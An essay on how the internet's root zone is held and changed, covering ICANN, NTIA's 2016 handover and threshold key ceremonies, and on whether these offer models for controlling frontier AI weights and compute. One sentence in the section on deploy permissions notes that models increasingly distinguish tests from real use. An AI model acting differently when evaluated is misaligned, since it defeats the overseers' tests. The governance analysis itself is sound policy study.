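# Custody of the internet's root zone as a model for controlling powerful AI

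## The root zone, frontier AI and the meaning of custody

The root zone is the top level of the internet's naming system. It lists every top-level domain (.com, .org, .de and the rest) and the servers that answer for each one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, coordinates it, and Verisign, an American company, edits and publishes it under contract. Until October 2016, every change also needed approval from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The US government then gave up that role, and no other government took it over.

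Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises similar questions about who should control the models, on whose behalf, and who could take control away from a holder who misused it. Whether the root zone offers any guidance depends on how the root zone and frontier AI each work.

### One look-up

When someone types www.example.org into a browser, the name has to be converted into a numerical address, which computers on the internet use to reach each other. The user's computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that an internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it first queries a root server, which replies with the list of servers for .org. One of the .org servers refers the resolver to the servers for example.org, and one of those returns the address, which is 198.51.100.52 in the example from ICANN's *Tutorial on Root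 Server System* (2021). The browser can then contact the website.

Most look-ups never reach a root server, because resolvers store the answers they receive. The root's records stay valid for 24 or 48 hours, according to a draft FAQ from RSSAC, the committee that advises ICANN on the root servers. A resolver that looked up .org this morning goes straight to the .org servers this afternoon. The root determines only which top-level domains exist and which servers answer for them, while routers direct traffic. But a mistake in the root's .org records would spread to every name ending in .org as the stored copies expired.

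The resolver still has to find the root servers in the first place, and it cannot look them up by name. It relies on a "root hints" file of their addresses, which, as IANA's *Root Name Servers* explains, often comes built into the software. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the old name for the clerical work of keeping the root zone, the top-level pools of internet addresses and the registries of protocol numbers. ICANN does that work.)

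*IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) gives the standard argument for having exactly one root. It comes from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers that oversees the design of internet protocols. If two providers used different roots, two people clicking on the same link could arrive at different sites. The protocol cannot correct this, because a resolver takes the first answer it receives and assumes it is valid. Dividing the root by rule does not help either. The Board imagined one authority assigning the names with an odd number of characters and another assigning the even ones. Both would have to obey a single rule, so there would again be a single name space.

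Karl Auerbach, a California lawyer who won election as an ICANN director in 2000, disagrees. In a comment under CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root*, he wrote that competing roots work, that they can include every existing name, and that the present root is just the one most people have tacitly chosen. His position is close to the Board's. A rival root that copies every entry does no harm until it disagrees with the original about a name, and then the Board's problem returns. The Board also conceded that every resolver in effect "delegates" the top of the tree to root servers of its own choosing. The technology requires everyone to use the same list, but that list need not be ICANN's. People keep using ICANN's list out of habit, because the service is good, and because the first to leave would be at a disadvantage.

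### The list, the copies and the policy

People use "the root" for the list itself, for the machines that hand out copies of it, and for the decisions about who gets a domain. Different organisations look after each.

Twelve organisations run the root servers, including NASA, the US Army, the University of Maryland, Sweden's Netnod and Japan's WIDE Project. The servers go by thirteen names, the letters a to m, which covered more than a thousand physical machines in 2021. ICANN calls these organisations "publishers, not authors or editors". Netnod's *DNS root server FAQ* says that Netnod cannot control what the root zone contains and has no more influence over new top-level domains than any other member of the internet community. Decisions about those domains, such as whether .bank should exist and who should run it, go through ICANN's policy processes.

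The separation also limits ICANN, which has authority over the list but does not control the machines. Rules for the root server operators are still unsettled. A working group proposed a governance model for them, but the Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Responds to the ICANN Public Comment* (2025) objected that the model lacked the detail needed for accountability and transparency.

### One change, before and after October 2016

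NTIA (2014) illustrates how it handled a change with an invented top-level domain, .ntia, whose managers want to replace one name server, NS2, with another, NS4. They send their request to ICANN, whose staff check that it is complete, test the new configuration, ask the domain's listed contacts to agree, and look for any special legal obligations. Staff then repeat the technical tests in case something broke while the request was waiting. IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013) sets out these steps and adds a fuller assessment for any request to transfer a domain to a new manager.

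Before October 2016, the next step was an automated email from ICANN's system to NTIA. NTIA checked that the message had arrived securely, that it contained the standard summary of the change and a request for authorisation, and that ICANN had certified that it had followed procedure. NTIA did not review whether NS4 was a good choice of server. It described its role as clerical and "judgment free with regards to content", and it answered every request within 24 hours. In November 2014 it received 47 requests to change the root zone file. It also received 22 requests to create a top-level domain or move one to a new manager, which needed an additional approval before the ordinary process could start. Once NTIA had authorised a change, Verisign ran its own technical checks, edited the file and reported the serial number of the first version to include the change.

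Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* found no record of NTIA ever declining to validate a root zone change that ICANN had approved. A contributor to CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* argued, in effect, that the paperwork didn't matter, because NTIA could bypass ICANN and send Verisign its own instructions, and Congress or a president could compel it to. These accounts are compatible, since NTIA's check was a formality, but only NTIA was in a position to stop a change or order one.

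Removing NTIA's authorising role took some engineering. Verisign and ICANN's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal Related to the IANA Functions Stewardship Transition* (2015) proposed duplicating the whole system, with ICANN confirming each request in the copy while NTIA continued to authorise it in the original. Software would compare the two resulting files twice a day. The test would succeed after three months without an unexplained difference, and any such difference would restart the three months. During the test, only the file that NTIA had authorised would be published.

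Today the same request for .ntia would pass through two organisations. Under Verisign and ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), ICANN authenticates the request, checks it against published technical criteria and submits it to Verisign. Verisign may run its own validation and report a fault. ICANN then consults the domain's managers and decides whether to go ahead, and if it confirms the change, Verisign must process it. Verisign edits, signs and publishes the file, then notifies the root server operators, who fetch the new version. *Verisign gets eight more years running the root* (Murphy, 2024) calls the contract basically one for technical services, which is about right. The ICANN staff who process requests now also give the approval that once came from outside.

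### How signatures protect the list

Since 2010, digital signatures have guarded against attackers altering the list on its way to a resolver. A signer uses a private key to produce a signature from a piece of data, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If even one character of the data changes, the check fails. Verisign signs the root zone with a zone-signing key, and ICANN signs that key with its own key-signing key. Resolvers that check signatures store the public half of ICANN's key, use it to verify Verisign's key, and then use Verisign's key to check the root zone. ICANN uses the private half of its key at ceremonies, usually four a year, in which outside volunteers take part. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, ICANN typically signs the zone-signing keys for a three-month period at each one. The ceremony therefore approves keys in advance, and participants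 do not vote on whether .ntia gets its new server. A valid signature proves that the data came unaltered from the key-holder, but not that the change was proper.

Changing the top key is slow because resolvers worldwide need the public half of the new key before the old one is retired. ICANN first changed it in 2018 and did so again on 11 October 2026. JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, said in its notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the second change went to plan, though there were reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

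### What there is to hold in frontier AI

AI has no single list at the top, as the internet's naming system does. Anyone who wanted to control a frontier model on behalf of others would have to hold at least one of four things.

One is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, which are stored as a very large computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and the copy works as well as the original. The root zone is public, but a copy of it gives its holder no power over names, because other people's resolvers will go on using the original.

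Another is compute, meaning the chips and processing time needed to train or run a model, and the data centres that house the chips. Chips occupy buildings and draw electricity, so an inspector can at least find and count them. Developers expect compute to remain important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment. The same report described models that become more capable when they use more computing power to work out an answer. Control of compute therefore affects what a finished model can do as well as who can build one.

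The remaining two are permissions. A custodian might decide who may train a model above some size, or who may deploy one by using it or offering it to customers. Permission to train is hard to tie to a single date, although it comes earlier and looks safer. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a model that passed at one date may be considerably more capable some months later. Permission to deploy comes when there is a finished system to examine, but the examination can miss dangerous abilities, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Neither permission has an obvious counterpart to the form that NTIA checked. A clerk can verify in an hour that a request to replace NS2 followed procedure, but there is no agreed procedure of that kind for a new model.

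### Custody and its five tasks

Custody here means controlling something on behalf of others, under rules the holder cannot change alone. The last condition matters most. ICANN and Verisign each publish a statement of how they manage their keys, and their *First Amendment to the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2024) bars either from revising its statement without the other's written agreement. A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers, under a safety policy it wrote and can change itself, possesses the weights but does not have custody of them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. When they wrote, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. A company cannot change a legal requirement alone, so its possession starts to become custody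 where the law sets the rules.

The work of a custodian divides into five tasks, and one organisation need not do them all.

*Authorising* is approving or refusing a particular act. NTIA did this for changes to the root zone; for AI, the act might be a training run or a release. *Operating* is the daily work. For the root zone, this means processing requests, editing the file and serving copies of it; for AI, it means running data centres and models. *Holding keys* means keeping a secret that is needed for an act to work or for others to accept its result. ICANN and Verisign hold the root's signing keys, and an AI equivalent would be whatever unlocks the weights or the chips. A key-holder may have no authority to judge whether the act should go ahead.

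*Inspecting* means checking the work from outside. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* provides the public with scripts, logs and photographs of the key ceremonies, and independent audit reports. For AI, inspection would mean testing models and verifying what the chips are doing. *Replacing* means giving a custodian's job to another. Verisign has to maintain two plans for handing over its role, one orderly and one for emergencies, and ICANN's constituencies can remove its directors. A dismissed custodian of an AI model might keep a copy of the weights, so replacement would require more than a change of contract.

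People hold four competing views on who should do these tasks for frontier AI. Some would copy the root zone's institution and give authorisation to a multistakeholder body, in which companies, engineers, users and governments share decisions and governments do not have the final say. Others would copy the way the root zone's keys are controlled, so that nobody could use or release a dangerous model until several independent people had agreed. A third group would put governments in charge, arguing that only states can make and enforce binding law. A fourth group opposes any central custodian and would leave control dispersed. They expect a single holder of so much power to abuse it, lose it to somebody worse, or fail to contain a technology that others can copy.

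## The case for handing AI oversight to a body like ICANN

Supporters of multistakeholder AI oversight can cite the root zone handover as a precedent. The United States had sole authority over a chokepoint on which every country depended. It gave that authority to an organisation that no government runs, and the internet kept working. On this view, a government could do the same with AI if the handover were slow and conditional, and if the people who rely on the system negotiated the terms of the transfer.

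Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in the long fight over ICANN, comes closest to defending this view in full. Mueller's book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* came out in May 2025. According to *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), a summary from the Internet Governance Project, the policy group Mueller heads, ICANN has kept the internet's registries out of geopolitical power struggles, and governance by non-state bodies increasingly looks better than the alternative. Neither Mueller nor the other veterans of internet governance who have written about AI have proposed an ICANN for AI. The case for one rests mostly on ICANN's history, which is more complicated than short accounts suggest.

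### Jon Postel's redirection and the founding of ICANN

For years one man, the computer scientist Jon Postel, kept the list. He took on the job as a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and continued it at the University of Southern California under contracts with the Defense Department's research agency. By the mid-1990s a company called Network Solutions ran the main root server and sold names in .com, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. The twelve other root servers copied its file every day.

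The arrangement suited a research network but few others. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually known as the White Paper, listed the complaints: Network Solutions had no competition, trademark owners were in disputes with the holders of domain names, users outside the United States wanted a say, and the people deciding whether to add top-level domains were not formally accountable to the internet's users. Postel had proposed up to 150 new top-level domains in 1996, and other engineers heavily criticized the plan. A committee then proposed seven, but critics objected that engineers had dominated it and that businesses had too little say.

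On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the other root servers and asked them to fetch the root zone from his machine instead of from Network Solutions. In the email, which Craig Simon reproduced on an internet history mailing list (Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*), Postel called the change "a small step" in a transition and promised an exact copy of the existing data. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five operators had switched, while the Internet Hall of Fame says eight. According to a later recollection in the mailing-list thread *Jon Postel's papers*, Postel won over more than half of the operators before one of them, possibly the Army's, told Network Solutions. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on the internet, was soon on the phone with Postel and the university's lawyers.

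Postel told the press it was a test, and on 3 February asked the operators to switch back. Engineers still disagree about his motive. Dave Crocker, on the same mailing list, thought Postel was taking a sensible precaution in case Network Solutions "went rogue". Simon doubts it was a test, because the original email did not mention one and because Magaziner said in a taped interview that Postel had suggested calling it a test to save face. Publicly, Magaziner told reporters that he admired and trusted Postel and did not expect it to happen again.

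Users noticed nothing, since the data was the same. But the operators had moved because Postel asked them to, and they moved back because he asked again, after the White House had called. Randy Bush, another engineer, wrote in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?* (2002) that the test convinced Washington and the big companies that engineers could not be trusted, and so power over the root went to Washington and ICANN. If Bush is right, the government had to take the root from an informal community of engineers before it could hand it to a formal organization.

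The Commerce Department published a draft plan two days after Postel's email, received more than 650 comments and issued the White Paper on 10 June. The White Paper invited the internet's private-sector users to form a non-profit corporation, and said the government would use four principles to decide whether to deal with it: stability, competition, private "bottom-up" coordination and representation of users around the world. It said governments could run their own country domains, but that neither they nor intergovernmental organisations should otherwise take part in managing names and addresses. NTIA hoped to end its role before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for doing so.

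ICANN took shape that autumn. Postel was to be its chief technology officer but died in October, just as it was forming.

### Why the United States stayed for sixteen more years

The 2000 deadline passed with the US government still in its oversight role, partly because of how ICANN had behaved. Mueller recalled in an interview with Tech Policy Press (Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*) that Postel had chosen the first board "somewhat secretly". The Commerce Department approved the new body but told it to create a membership that would help to elect directors. ICANN delayed, then held an election for some of the seats, and several of its critics won. The rest of the board kept them out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN after that, and the government concluded that it could not yet give up its role.

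The US government also had plenty of leverage over ICANN and an obvious political reason to keep it. According to a legal history on Jotwell, the root zone file sat on a Network Solutions computer, and the company was unlikely to obey ICANN if the government told it not to. Officials feared being accused of "losing the Internet". They repeatedly revised their agreements with ICANN, giving it a little more independence each time. From 2000, they also contracted it to perform the IANA functions, at no cost to the government.

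Other governments asked why one country should have this position. In the autumn of 2005, a month before a United Nations summit in Tunis, the European Union proposed an intergovernmental body to oversee ICANN. The United States responded with an enormous lobbying campaign, according to APC, a network of civil-society groups. On 7 November, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to Jack Straw, the foreign secretary of Britain, which then held the EU presidency. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) suggests that the letter may have decided the matter. The Independent reported that, under the compromise, a new UN forum would discuss internet issues and ICANN would keep running the system. DW's *EU Pleased With Internet Agreement* (2005) noted that American control was largely intact.

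The complaint came up again at every international meeting. When governments met at the end of 2012 to revise the world's telecommunications rules, by Mueller's account, they beat the United States "over the head" with the contradiction between preaching governance without governments and keeping a special power for itself. Mueller told Hendrix that the administration somehow came to think the way out was to do what it had promised in 1998.

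In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American surveillance. Mueller concedes that the spying had nothing to do with the root zone, but thinks it was not entirely unfair to connect them. The United States had asked the world to trust it as a neutral steward, and after the disclosures that was much harder to do. On 7 October the heads of ten internet organisations, including ICANN, the US government's own contractor, warned in the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013) that pervasive surveillance had undermined users' trust. They called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and the IANA functions. Mueller (2013), in *The core Internet institutions abandon the US Government*, described the statement as a break with three decades of American dominance.

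### The terms of March 2014

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role, and asked ICANN to convene the internet's users to plan what should replace it. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four principles: support and enhance the multistakeholder model; maintain the security, stability and resilience of the naming system; meet the needs of the customers of the IANA functions; and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would refuse any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. Its role would stay the same until it accepted a plan.

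The principles look vague, but NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) later spelled out what they meant. Security, for instance, required authority to stay distributed, so that the system had no single point of failure, manipulation or capture. Meeting customers' needs meant setting clear service levels, conducting audits, and keeping policymaking separate from implementation. Openness meant neutral, "judgment-free" administration, so that nobody could use the root to interfere with speech.

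On one of two drafting tracks, a coordination group asked each set of IANA customers to write its own plan. The engineers who develop internet protocols wanted almost no change, because they already had a working agreement with ICANN. The five regional registries that hand out internet addresses asked for a service contract they could withdraw from. The domain-name group had the hardest job, which took more than 100 calls and meetings and 4,000 emails. Its plan moved the clerical work into a separate ICANN affiliate, set up a committee of customers to monitor the affiliate's performance, and gave ICANN's constituencies a way to replace it.

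The domain-name group also examined NTIA's approval of each change to the root zone, decided that this step added little to security, and dropped it. It kept another of NTIA's powers, the approval of major changes to how the root itself is built and run, and gave it to ICANN's board, which must consider the recommendations of a standing committee of technical and operational experts.

The other track dealt with ICANN's behaviour. After three rounds of public comment, a working group of 28 appointed members and 172 other participants proposed the Empowered Community, the legal body through which ICANN's constituencies can overrule the board. ICANN wanted independence, but its users would not agree to it until ICANN had accepted limits on its power, so the domain-name group made its own plan conditional on these reforms.

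The work took two years and, by NTIA's count, 33,000 messages, 600 meetings and calls, and more than 26,000 hours of participants' time. NTIA's contract with ICANN was due to end in September 2015, well before the plan was ready, so NTIA extended it by a year and could have extended it for three more.

ICANN delivered the plan on 10 March 2016, and in June NTIA found that it met every condition. NTIA had started the process and wanted it to succeed, so its approval is not strong evidence that the plan was good. But more than a dozen federal agencies also took part in the review, NTIA applied a standard test of internal controls recommended by Congress's audit office, and outside experts in corporate governance judged the prospect of a takeover by governments or companies "extremely remote". NTIA also noted some gaps, such as the lack of written standards of conduct for the new affiliate's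 board. It matters more that ICANN's board had already approved the new bylaws in May, before NTIA announced its verdict and four months before the contract ended.

### The fight in Washington

Some in Congress had been wary from the start. In a collection of reactions published by ICANN (2014), one congressional statement insisted that "under no circumstances" must the contract pass to a government and that Congress should keep a close watch. By 2016 Senator Ted Cruz was leading a campaign to stop the handover. Opponents argued that the United States had paid for the internet's early development and had a duty to protect it from China, Russia and Iran. The administration answered that an independent ICANN would protect it better, because other governments could no longer cite American control as a reason to demand their own.

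Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Paul Rosenzweig, a security consultant, made a more careful case for delay in *Recent Actions Cast Doubt on Whether ICANN Is Ready for Transition* (2016). They agreed that American oversight was untenable in the long run and that governments should not run the naming system. But they did not trust ICANN, which an arbitration panel had just criticised for breaking its own bylaws. They also did not trust ICANN's constituencies to stand up to its board, having watched them back down during the negotiations. Some of the promised reforms would not be ready until the summer of 2017, by which time the government would have lost its main source of leverage. Schaefer and Rosenzweig asked for a "test drive" of at least a year.

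Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that opponents claimed the government was giving away American property, the root zone file, without lawmakers' consent. They lacked the votes in Congress to block the handover, which Democrats and some Republicans supported. Four state attorneys general then sued, but a judge in Texas turned them down on Friday 30 September, and the contract expired at midnight.

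NTIA had argued that Congress never made any agency responsible for the naming system. NTIA was buying a service, it said, and an agency may stop buying a service it no longer needs. American authority over the root had never rested on a statute, so it could end without a treaty, a vote or a signature. A government that supervised AI under a licensing law would have to persuade a legislature to repeal or amend that law before it could give up its role, whereas in 2016 the administration could let a contract lapse.

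### Why each side agreed

When governments hand powers to an international body, they normally keep the right to take them back. The United States delegated work to ICANN in 1998 because ICANN had the expertise, but in 2016 it gave up its authority altogether. Kal Raustiala, a professor of international law, argues that this was a deliberate strategy to keep the naming system away from intergovernmental bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency (Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*). Authoritarian governments were pushing for control through those bodies, and American control had become their best argument.

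Those who wanted the United States out had different reasons, and several of them settled for their second choice. Brazil believed in state sovereignty but, by Mueller's account, argued that if the Americans wanted a multistakeholder body, they should be consistent and leave. Hamadoun Touré, the head of the ITU, welcomed the announcement, according to CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014), even though its terms ruled out his own organisation. ICANN's Noncommercial Stakeholder Group thought that one government's sole control of a global resource invited accusations of bias and encouraged countries to split off. Companies that sold or protected domain names mostly wanted predictability. One industry lawyer told Managing IP that cancelling the handover at that stage would have led to "a loss of trust".

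ICANN wanted autonomy. Mueller observed in 2014 that all organisations do, and warned that the internet community would need "countervailing forces" to keep ICANN in check. ICANN accepted the accountability reforms in exchange for autonomy.

The American side of the bargain is the hardest to reproduce. The United States gave up a power over the root zone that it had hardly used, to keep its rivals from getting it. A government with a lead in AI would be giving up something it values much more, so it would need to be that much more afraid of who might otherwise take control.

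### The conditions that mattered

Defenders of the handover say it worked partly because the task was small. NTIA's check was a formality, so its departure left no decisions for anyone to fight over. They also say it helped that there was already a community of expert users who could say what they needed. The coordination group asked these users, the IANA customers, to write the plans because they dealt with ICANN every day and made the policies it carried out.

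The record on deadlines is mixed. The one set in 1998 slipped by sixteen years, and the one in 2015 slipped by one. In 1998 NTIA named the day it hoped to leave before ICANN had been founded, let alone shown that it could be held to account. The later deadline seems to have slipped less because the 2014 plan for the handover came with written conditions, a process for meeting them, and the government's power to refuse the result. Until the final night, NTIA could have rejected the proposal or extended the contract, and everyone involved knew it. Schaefer and Rosenzweig also thought this leverage worked, which is why they wanted to keep it for another year.

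Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* quotes Mueller's book as calling the outcome "a moderately happy ending", with government by non-state actors now "clearly preferable to the alternatives". His main example of ICANN's neutrality is its refusal to remove Russian domains after the invasion of Ukraine. He also lists failings, including cumbersome policymaking and a slow response to European privacy law. But this is a single case, and it took eighteen years from the White Paper to the end of the contract. An AI custodian that took as long to establish would come too late to oversee many generations of models.

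### What veterans of internet governance recommend for AI

Konstantinos Komaitis, who spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, wrote *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023) as governments were preparing for their first AI safety summit, held in November 2023. Komaitis draws three lessons. First, states, companies and others have to collaborate, because AI is too complicated for any single kind of actor to govern. Second, poorer countries need to be involved from the beginning, because the internet community has spent years trying to repair a digital divide and Komaitis does not want to see another. Third, civil society needs to take part, because it reminds states of human rights and companies of their users. These lessons concern who should participate, but Komaitis does not say what participants should have the power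 to decide and does not suggest a new institution modelled on ICANN.

Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford who has held several roles in ICANN's community, is more sceptical. In *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (CircleID, early 2026), he attributes ICANN's origins to the right time, the right place and the right people, a Chinese formula for good fortune. The internet was just becoming commercial, the government that controlled the key resources wanted to spin them off, and a generation of engineers had been arguing about how to run the network since the 1980s. The politics were also favourable. Another CircleID article describes a growing belief in the 1990s that globalisation would benefit everybody.

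Mok also raises the question of funding, which admirers of ICANN tend to overlook. Each domain name has to be unique, so somebody has to keep the register, and whoever keeps it can charge fees. Those fees pay for ICANN and for the open meetings that make it multistakeholder. An AI model can work without being registered, so a custodian for AI would need other funding, and the obvious sources are governments and the companies it is supposed to oversee.

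People also wanted a single internet, but Mok asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments would like more competition and choice, and many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their languages and independence. Splitting the root zone would have hurt everyone, so even unhappy governments kept taking part, whereas a country that leaves an AI body can still use AI.

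Mok would carry over the principle of making decisions from the bottom up and sharing power. He finds none of this in AI, where governments and big companies have left no room for civil society and the international summits have turned into "roadshows" for investment. Sophia Bekele took Mok to be holding ICANN up as a model, and replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* with evidence from complaints against ICANN. Mok answered in a comment on 7 March 2026 that this was a misreading, and that he had answered "no" to the question of whether ICANN could be a model for AI governance.

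The most recent of these arguments comes from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. It appeared a few days before the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) assess the UN summit process that produced the 2005 compromise. They credit it with bringing in civil society and tying digital policy to development, which gave poorer countries a reason to take part. They also consider it wise that the process did not attempt a treaty or try to centralise rule-making. They fault it for producing too little, and critics have complained for years that the talk led to little action.

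Pielemeier and colleagues warn against "rote repetition or modeling", but their evidence concerns the discussion forum that the UN got in the 2005 deal, which left ICANN with the root zone. They want the new AI dialogue to stay open and non-binding like that forum, yet also to secure ambitious commitments and track whether anyone keeps them. These aims are in tension, since a body without authority can do little beyond publishing a list of broken promises. ICANN could get things done because changes to the root zone had to be made somewhere, and it received the requests.

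### The narrow-mandate objection

ICANN was never meant to govern what people do online, which counts against using it as a template for AI oversight. Its defenders and critics agree on this limit. The White Paper said that it dealt with the "narrow issues" of managing names and numbers and was not setting up a system of internet governance. Human rights, competition and tax law would continue to apply as before. The 2016 reforms made the limit explicit. As NTIA describes them, ICANN's mission excludes regulating services that use the naming system or the content those services carry. Bekele wrote that ICANN's mandate was never designed for content, data, cybersecurity or digital markets, and Mok agreed in reply.

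AI oversight would be almost entirely about conduct. A custodian would have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, or whether a customer may use it for a given purpose. ICANN's mission, by contrast, was strictly narrow. In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Chris McElroy, whose list of questions prompted Mok's article, asked whether AI governance could survive an attempt to cover both the technical layer of model weights and how people use them.

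One reply is that ICANN's work was always broader than described. NTIA's step was clerical, but ICANN decides which new top-level domains may exist and on what terms, and it can enforce public-interest commitments in its contracts with the companies that run them. Those decisions involve money, trademarks and sometimes national pride. A multistakeholder body has made them since 1998, so such a body can evidently exercise judgment.

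The history of the root zone also shows that the more discretion a task involved, the more safeguards people demanded before they would trust anyone else with it. In 1998 some commenters wanted to keep internet addresses separate from domain names, because addresses were a technical matter and names were heavily disputed. In 2014 the protocol engineers and the address registries, whose work involves little that outsiders dispute, again proposed to carry on much as before. The domain-name group needed a new affiliate, a new oversight committee and a reformed ICANN before it would agree. Deciding whether to release an AI model involves far more discretion than deciding whether .bank should exist.

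A better reply is to give the body a narrower job. Legislatures could set the rules, and a multistakeholder body could check that a developer had followed them, for example by confirming that it had run the required tests and that an independent evaluator had signed the results. NTIA insisted on the same separation between making policy and carrying it out. The body would also have something close to the form that NTIA used to check.

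A body like ICANN should come after people agree on what it would check. NTIA could oversee the root zone without making judgments of its own because engineers had spent decades agreeing on what a correct change looked like, and a bad change would soon stop a domain from loading. People have not yet agreed on what passing an AI test means. Until they do, whoever writes the tests holds the real power, and a body that only checks the paperwork has little to oversee. Governments are also unlikely to let others write the tests. They accepted an advisory role at ICANN in part because the root zone doesn't determine what anyone may say, build or sell. A body that could stop the release of a model with military uses would make such decisions, and few governments would be content only to advise it.

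## The case for splitting the keys

A multistakeholder body for AI would need companies, governments and users to agree on its members and powers. Some people instead want to ensure that no custodian can act alone, because any custodian may make a mistake, abuse its power or give in to pressure. They think the part of the root zone most worth copying is the procedure for using its key-signing key, the key at the top of its chain of signatures. ICANN keeps that key in its own safes, in buildings its staff run, but under its normal procedure it cannot use the key unless three volunteers from outside the organisation turn up.

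A similar procedure might control the decryption of an AI model's weights. The developer, a regulator and some independent experts could each hold a credential, and none would have to trust the others completely.

This is generally called threshold control, where any m of n holders can act together but fewer than m cannot. Raising m makes the key harder to misuse but easier to block. With seven holders and a threshold of three, misuse takes three dishonest people, and blocking takes five who are absent or stubborn. With a threshold of five, misuse takes five people, but three can block.

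### Sharing a secret among three people

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret like this in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line, y = 5 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Ana gets the height at x = 1, which is 8. Ben gets the height at x = 2, which is 11, and Chloe gets the height at x = 3, which is 14.

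Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out the secret. Between Ana's point and Chloe's, the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from Ana's 8 gives 5. Between Ben's point and Chloe's, the line rises by 3 over one step, and going back two steps from Ben's 11 also gives 5.

Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone if everyone does the arithmetic modulo 17, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 16. Her share fits a secret of 5 if the slope is 3, and a secret of 0 if the slope is 8. It also fits a secret of 10 if the slope is 15, because 10 + 15 = 25, which wraps round to 8. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits her share with exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so she has no reason to prefer any of them. In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, she could have ruled out every secret above 8.

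Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. A threshold of three uses a parabola, because three points are enough to fix one, and a threshold of five uses a curve with terms up to x⁴. Real secrets are numbers much larger than 5, and the arithmetic wraps round at a much larger prime.

The mathematics leaves two problems unsolved. Whoever sets up the scheme knows the secret, and whoever later combines the holders' shares sees it and can keep a copy. Sharing therefore protects a secret only until its first use, unless the holders have some way to use it without anybody seeing it.

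### What the volunteers hold

ICANN keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates the key internally and uses it without revealing it. The module can destroy the key if somebody tries to break in, as a serving key-holder explains in *Signing the root in public* (2025), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific region's address registry. Each working module contains the whole key, but ICANN splits the means of switching the module on and, separately, the means of restoring the key from a backup.

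PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the rules. PTI (Public Technical Identifiers) is the ICANN affiliate that has done the IANA work since the handover. Two groups of outside volunteers, called trusted community representatives, take part. Fourteen are crypto officers, seven for each of ICANN's two sites. Each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box in ICANN's safe, and the box contains smart cards in a tamper-evident bag. Cards from any three of a site's seven officers will activate a module there.

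Seven more volunteers are recovery key share holders. ICANN keeps an encrypted backup of the signing key, and each of these volunteers stores a share of the decryption key in a bag in a place they control. Any five of the seven can rebuild the decryption key. They would need to do so only if the working modules failed, but each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

| Role | Drawn from | Controls | Number needed |
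|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | ICANN's side | Entry to the safe room, together with a witness | 1 |
| Internal witness | ICANN's side | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator | 1 |
| Safe security controllers | ICANN's side | The modules and the deposit boxes | 1 from each of two pairs |
| Crypto officers | Outside volunteers | The smart cards that activate a module | 3 of 7 |
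| Recovery key share holders | Outside volunteers | Shares of the key that decrypts the backups | 5 of 7, for recovery only |

ICANN recently added Thales Luna modules alongside its older Keyper devices. The new modules protect their backups differently, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same thresholds for both makes, three of seven to operate and five of seven to recover. For the new modules, PTI lists crypto officers as well as share holders among the people who can rebuild the backup key.

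### A ceremony in Culpeper

The ceremonies alternate between El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and Culpeper, Virginia. The latest was in Culpeper on 12 November 2026, and the agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) allowed four and a half hours for it.

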